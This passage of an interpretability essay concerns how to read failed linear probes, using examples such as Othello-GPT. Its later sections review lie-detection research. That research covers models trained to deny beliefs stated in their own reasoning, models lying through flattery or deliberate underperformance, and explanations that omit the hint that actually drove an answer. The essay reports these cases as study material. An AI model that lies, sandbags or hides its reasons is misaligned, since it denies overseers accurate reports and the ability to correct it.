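Researchers can measure how often a probe would fail on a good target. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, includes a control in which researchers plant a known signal in the labels. A null result is informative only if the tool recovers a planted signal of similar size. For a linear probe, one could add a small vector to every activation, with its sign set by a random label, and check that a probe trained in the usual way recovers the label. This check would detect too little data or bad training but not a wrong target, so the colour probes on Othello-GPT would probably have passed it.

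A test's sensitivity can vary between layers of the same model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a direction from a model's activations harms its predictions of a particular concept. To check the test, the researchers removed directions that ought to matter. On the small language model Pythia-160m, the test detected 79% of these at layer 4 and all of them at layer 8, so a negative result is stronger evidence at layer 8. On a larger model, it detected only 7% at one layer, but the check had failed there because the removal usually harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions.

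*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a measurement indicated absence at a position where its positive control scored below a random direction. It recommends calculating a test's statistical power before running it. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to do part of this for probes, using a small pilot study to estimate how many samples are needed to tell two probing set-ups apart.

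The chance that a failed probe had the wrong target is the hardest number to estimate. Published reversals probably exaggerate it, because a reversal is a positive, surprising result and so is more likely to be published than a confirmed failure. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked at abstracts on machine learning for fluid equations. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

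Suppose researchers recheck 100 failed probes and a new target works for 20. If they publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the remaining failures, readers will see 16 of each and may conclude that half of all failures come from a wrong target, when the true share is a fifth. Selective reporting can also make wrong targets look rarer than they are, because a researcher whose first target fails and whose second works may report only the second.

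Complete records would help with both problems. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports the outcomes of all 141 hypotheses it tested. About 70 were decisively negative, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest control. A similar record of probe targets would give a much better estimate than a collection of famous reversals.

### Signs of a wrong target

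A nonlinear probe may succeed on a target where a linear one failed. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of a nonlinear encoding, but a nonlinear probe can also compute a badly chosen target from linear parts. To extend the example, suppose we split the 0.2 for "H is false" equally between a nonlinear encoding and no usable encoding. Suppose also that the nonlinear probe succeeds 90% of the time when the information is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. Its success nearly rules out the possibility of no usable encoding but doesn't help distinguish H from a nonlinear encoding, so the probability of H rises from 0.56 to 0.71 and that of a nonlinear encoding from 0.22 to 0.28.

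A linear probe's exact score is more specific evidence than the fact that it failed. Researchers can compare it with the score expected from knowing one part of the answer and guessing the rest. The Othello colour probes came close to the 73.5% expected from detecting filled squares and guessing their colours, which suggests that colour was the part to relabel. A match like this could be a coincidence, so researchers would do well to check a second prediction, such as the accuracy on filled squares alone.

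Scores below chance on a subset are better evidence, because missing information would produce them only by luck. On 200 statements, half of them true, guessing will score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. The truth probes scored 37% on negated facts, well below this range. Overall accuracy can hide such scores, since 90% on one half of the data and 10% on the other average to 50%. Researchers should therefore break down a failed probe's results by every context variable they can think of.

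The clearest sign that a failed probe was aimed at the wrong variable is that separate probes fitted in each context point in nearly opposite directions, as Nanda's probes for odd and even moves did. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.09 of zero. Cosines can mislead, so a useful second check is to apply one context's probe to the other context with its answers swapped. Both checks require the researcher to guess the context variable first, and splitting the Othello games at random would not have revealed the reversal.

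### Signs that the variable is missing

Activations still contain almost anything the input determines, so a "missing" variable here is one the network has not put into a form later layers can easily use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of all attempted probes is strong but defeasible evidence that the network has no information about the target or anything correlated with it. This argument requires a wide range of probes. Ownership is almost uncorrelated with colour, so the failure of every linear colour probe was no evidence against the network representing ownership.

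If nonlinear probes also fail, the case that the information is absent is stronger, provided those probes can recover a planted signal. Even then, the result may apply only to the position probed. In the container-moving tasks, probes for the containers' contents failed at the position where the model was choosing its next action but succeeded at the words naming the objects.

Sometimes the activations show that relabelling the probe's target would not help. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, used linear probes to test whether vision models represent the air pressure at the centre of tropical cyclones. In intense storms, the models gave nearly the same activations to cyclones at 905 and 915 hectopascals, which look almost identical from above. Replacing the pressure with its logarithm or square would leave those activations unchanged, so a probe still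 could not separate the two storms.

What a failed probe can support also depends on whether the network's behaviour requires the variable. If the task does not need it, as with the objects' colours in the original container task, there is little reason to expect a probe to find it. But if a network performs well on a task that cannot be done without the variable, the information must be somewhere in the network, as with the numbers in OLMo 2 32B.

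Finally, the researcher can intervene. A failed probe gives no trustworthy direction to edit, but the researcher can copy in a whole activation from an input that differs only in the variable. If the output doesn't change, later layers probably don't use the variable at that position. This tests whether the network uses the variable, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from whether it has formed a representation of the variable at all. In the last two layers of an Othello network, edits to the represented board state had no effect, although linear probes could still decode it.

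### Can the linear hypothesis be wrong?

If researchers can explain every failed linear probe by saying it had the wrong target, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the linear representation hypothesis. H has this weakness because it refers to "some natural variable", and nobody can test every natural variable. Without the word "natural", H would be trivially true, because a researcher can invent labels to fit any probe.

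Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one feature, which makes the claim testable but leaves open whether the general hypothesis is any good. Risky predictions can still support the hypothesis if they prove correct. Olah's prediction about the Othello board was risky because Nanda could have failed to find a linear encoding. A single correct prediction is modest evidence, and a list of risky predictions that included the wrong ones would be much better.

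Researchers can also limit the risk of a false success by writing down a short list of relabellings beforehand. If a worthless target has a 1% chance of passing, trying 5 independent targets gives a 5% chance of at least one false success, and trying 100 gives a 63% chance. A new variable should also predict what edits will do. Ownership predicted that one vector would work on both players' turns, which labels invented to fit the probe's mistakes could not have predicted.

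For some encodings, relabelling the target does not make a linear probe work. Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Csordás and colleagues that GRUs, an older type of network, store a token's position in concentric layers. In a simplified version, the activation is r × u, where the length r gives the position and the direction u gives the token. If the directions average to zero across tokens, any weighted sum of the activation's components also averages to zero at every position, so it is uncorrelated with position, its logarithm or any other function of position alone.

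A defender of the hypothesis could still multiply position by something that depends on the token, as the Othello labels multiply colour by turn. This takes one extra bit for two tokens pointing in opposite directions, but many more for thousands of tokens, and the relabelling then starts to look like an excuse. Whether this case refutes the hypothesis depends on how much context the rules allow a relabelling to use, which is a good reason to set the rules before looking at the results.

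Other counterexamples are disputed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that circles like the one formed by the months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each linear and one-dimensional, so these circles don't necessarily count against the hypothesis. It also reports features that seem to store coordinates, which may be real exceptions.

We would have good evidence against linearity if a network's task required the state, nonlinear probes recovered the state, edits made through those probes worked, and linear probes failed on every target in a list that both sides had accepted beforehand. Othello-GPT met all of these conditions except the last.

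### Should a failure count only as "not established"?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a strict rule for negative results. The study tests whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this sentence, three models chose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of explanations from two of the models, and about 6% from the third, mentioned the expert as a reason.

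Eftekharizadeh first tried to represent the expert's choice along a single direction, but this failed on held-out questions. The choice had up to seven possible values, and there is no reason for them to lie along one line. Giving each option its own vector explained 94% to 97% of the variance in how the activations changed when the named option changed. The single direction was another wrong target, which Eftekharizadeh caught during development.

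The next test removed the recovered direction to see whether the explanation changed. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at about 0.28% of the effect of naming a different option. This was larger than the effect of random directions matched to the spread of the activations. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, and the criterion set beforehand required less than half. In a fourth model, one test met the criterion, but the edits along the real direction were about three to twelve times as large as those in the controls.

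Eftekharizadeh concludes that a negative result supports only a verdict of "not established" for the pathway tested. The explanation might draw on the expert's choice through another set of directions, a nonlinear encoding or a part of the model that the study did not edit. The study allowed changes of method only on development data, and analysed the test data once for each model. If researchers keep replacing methods after each failure on the test data, "the eventual success of one of them is not evidence". The same rule would suit relabelling, where researchers could look for a better target on one part of the data and then test it once on another.

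"Not established" is the right wording for that study, because any effect on the explanations was probably small and nobody knew how sensitive the tests were. But it is too cautious as a rule for every failed probe. If the target is right and the probe would have worked 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of H from 0.8 to 0.17 in the example above, and a researcher who reports only "not established" leaves out this change.

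### Lie detectors

Lie detection has an extra difficulty because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Earlier researchers had tested detectors on *model organisms*, models trained to show a particular behaviour, such as concealing a secret. If such a model has only learned a fixed reply and holds no contrary belief, its false statements are not lies. A detector that finds no lie is then correct but counts as a failure, and one that flags a lie counts as a success even though it has detected something else.

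The team surveyed seven families of organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs in question. One model trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. The team therefore considers both positive and negative results from earlier evaluations hard to interpret. It also found a calibration error in one earlier positive result. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies detected from at least 96% to 73%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

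Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. To check that these beliefs were more than memorized replies, the team tested the gender and maths organisms on new kinds of tasks. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

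The team compared these organisms with models that were only prompted to lie. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
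| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe scored a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), although its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. Much of its low accuracy may come from the threshold, which the team set so that 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies.

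To test whether the type of lie or the training caused the failures, the team prompted untrained models to keep the same secret about gender. The first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored near chance, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether it is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the organisms to lie caused its drop.

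These detectors failed on the verified organisms too, so unverified beliefs can't be the only reason that detectors fail. Some labels may still be wrong, because written reasoning is imperfect evidence of belief. Selecting organisms by their reasoning also favoured a fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, which scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but they think that models probably do have a representation of honesty.

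Past detectors may also have failed because researchers trained them on lies the model had not produced itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected models' own lies in 12 settings, such as role-play, flattery and deliberate underperformance. To identify the lies, they recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half.

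AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. Using the models' own lies was therefore not enough to make the detectors generalize, though mismatched lies may have made earlier detectors worse.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations, and two of them concern the target. A model that gives in to pressure may be reacting by reflex, without any intention to mislead, or playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes. In both cases, "lie" would be the wrong label. The third explanation is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer, so the information the detector needs is missing. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the labels were clearly uncertain, since about 25% changed when another model reviewed them. Hopkins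 and colleagues limit their negative result to fine-tuning on model outputs and say that methods using internal representations might do better.

### How to word a negative claim

Researchers who report a negative result should state the network, layer, token position, data, type of probe and exact labels. They should compare the score with a relevant baseline and give the smallest planted signal that the same procedure could recover. They should also list the other targets they tried, including those that failed. After a single failure, they can safely say "linear probes did not recover this variable". To say "the network does not encode this variable linearly here", they need evidence that the probe would have found such an encoding. To say "the network does not represent this state", they need much more, including failed nonlinear probes, several different targets and tests of whether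 the network's behaviour depends on the state.

Yao and colleagues' cyclone study is a good example of how to report a failed probe. They fixed their targets in advance and reported that the models failed in intense storms, but said they were not claiming that vision models cannot learn the physics or that nonlinear probes could not recover it. The original Othello team could have reported its result similarly: "At every layer of this network, linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares as black, white or empty, while nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. We labelled discs only by colour, so linear probes may still recover the board if the discs are labelled differently."
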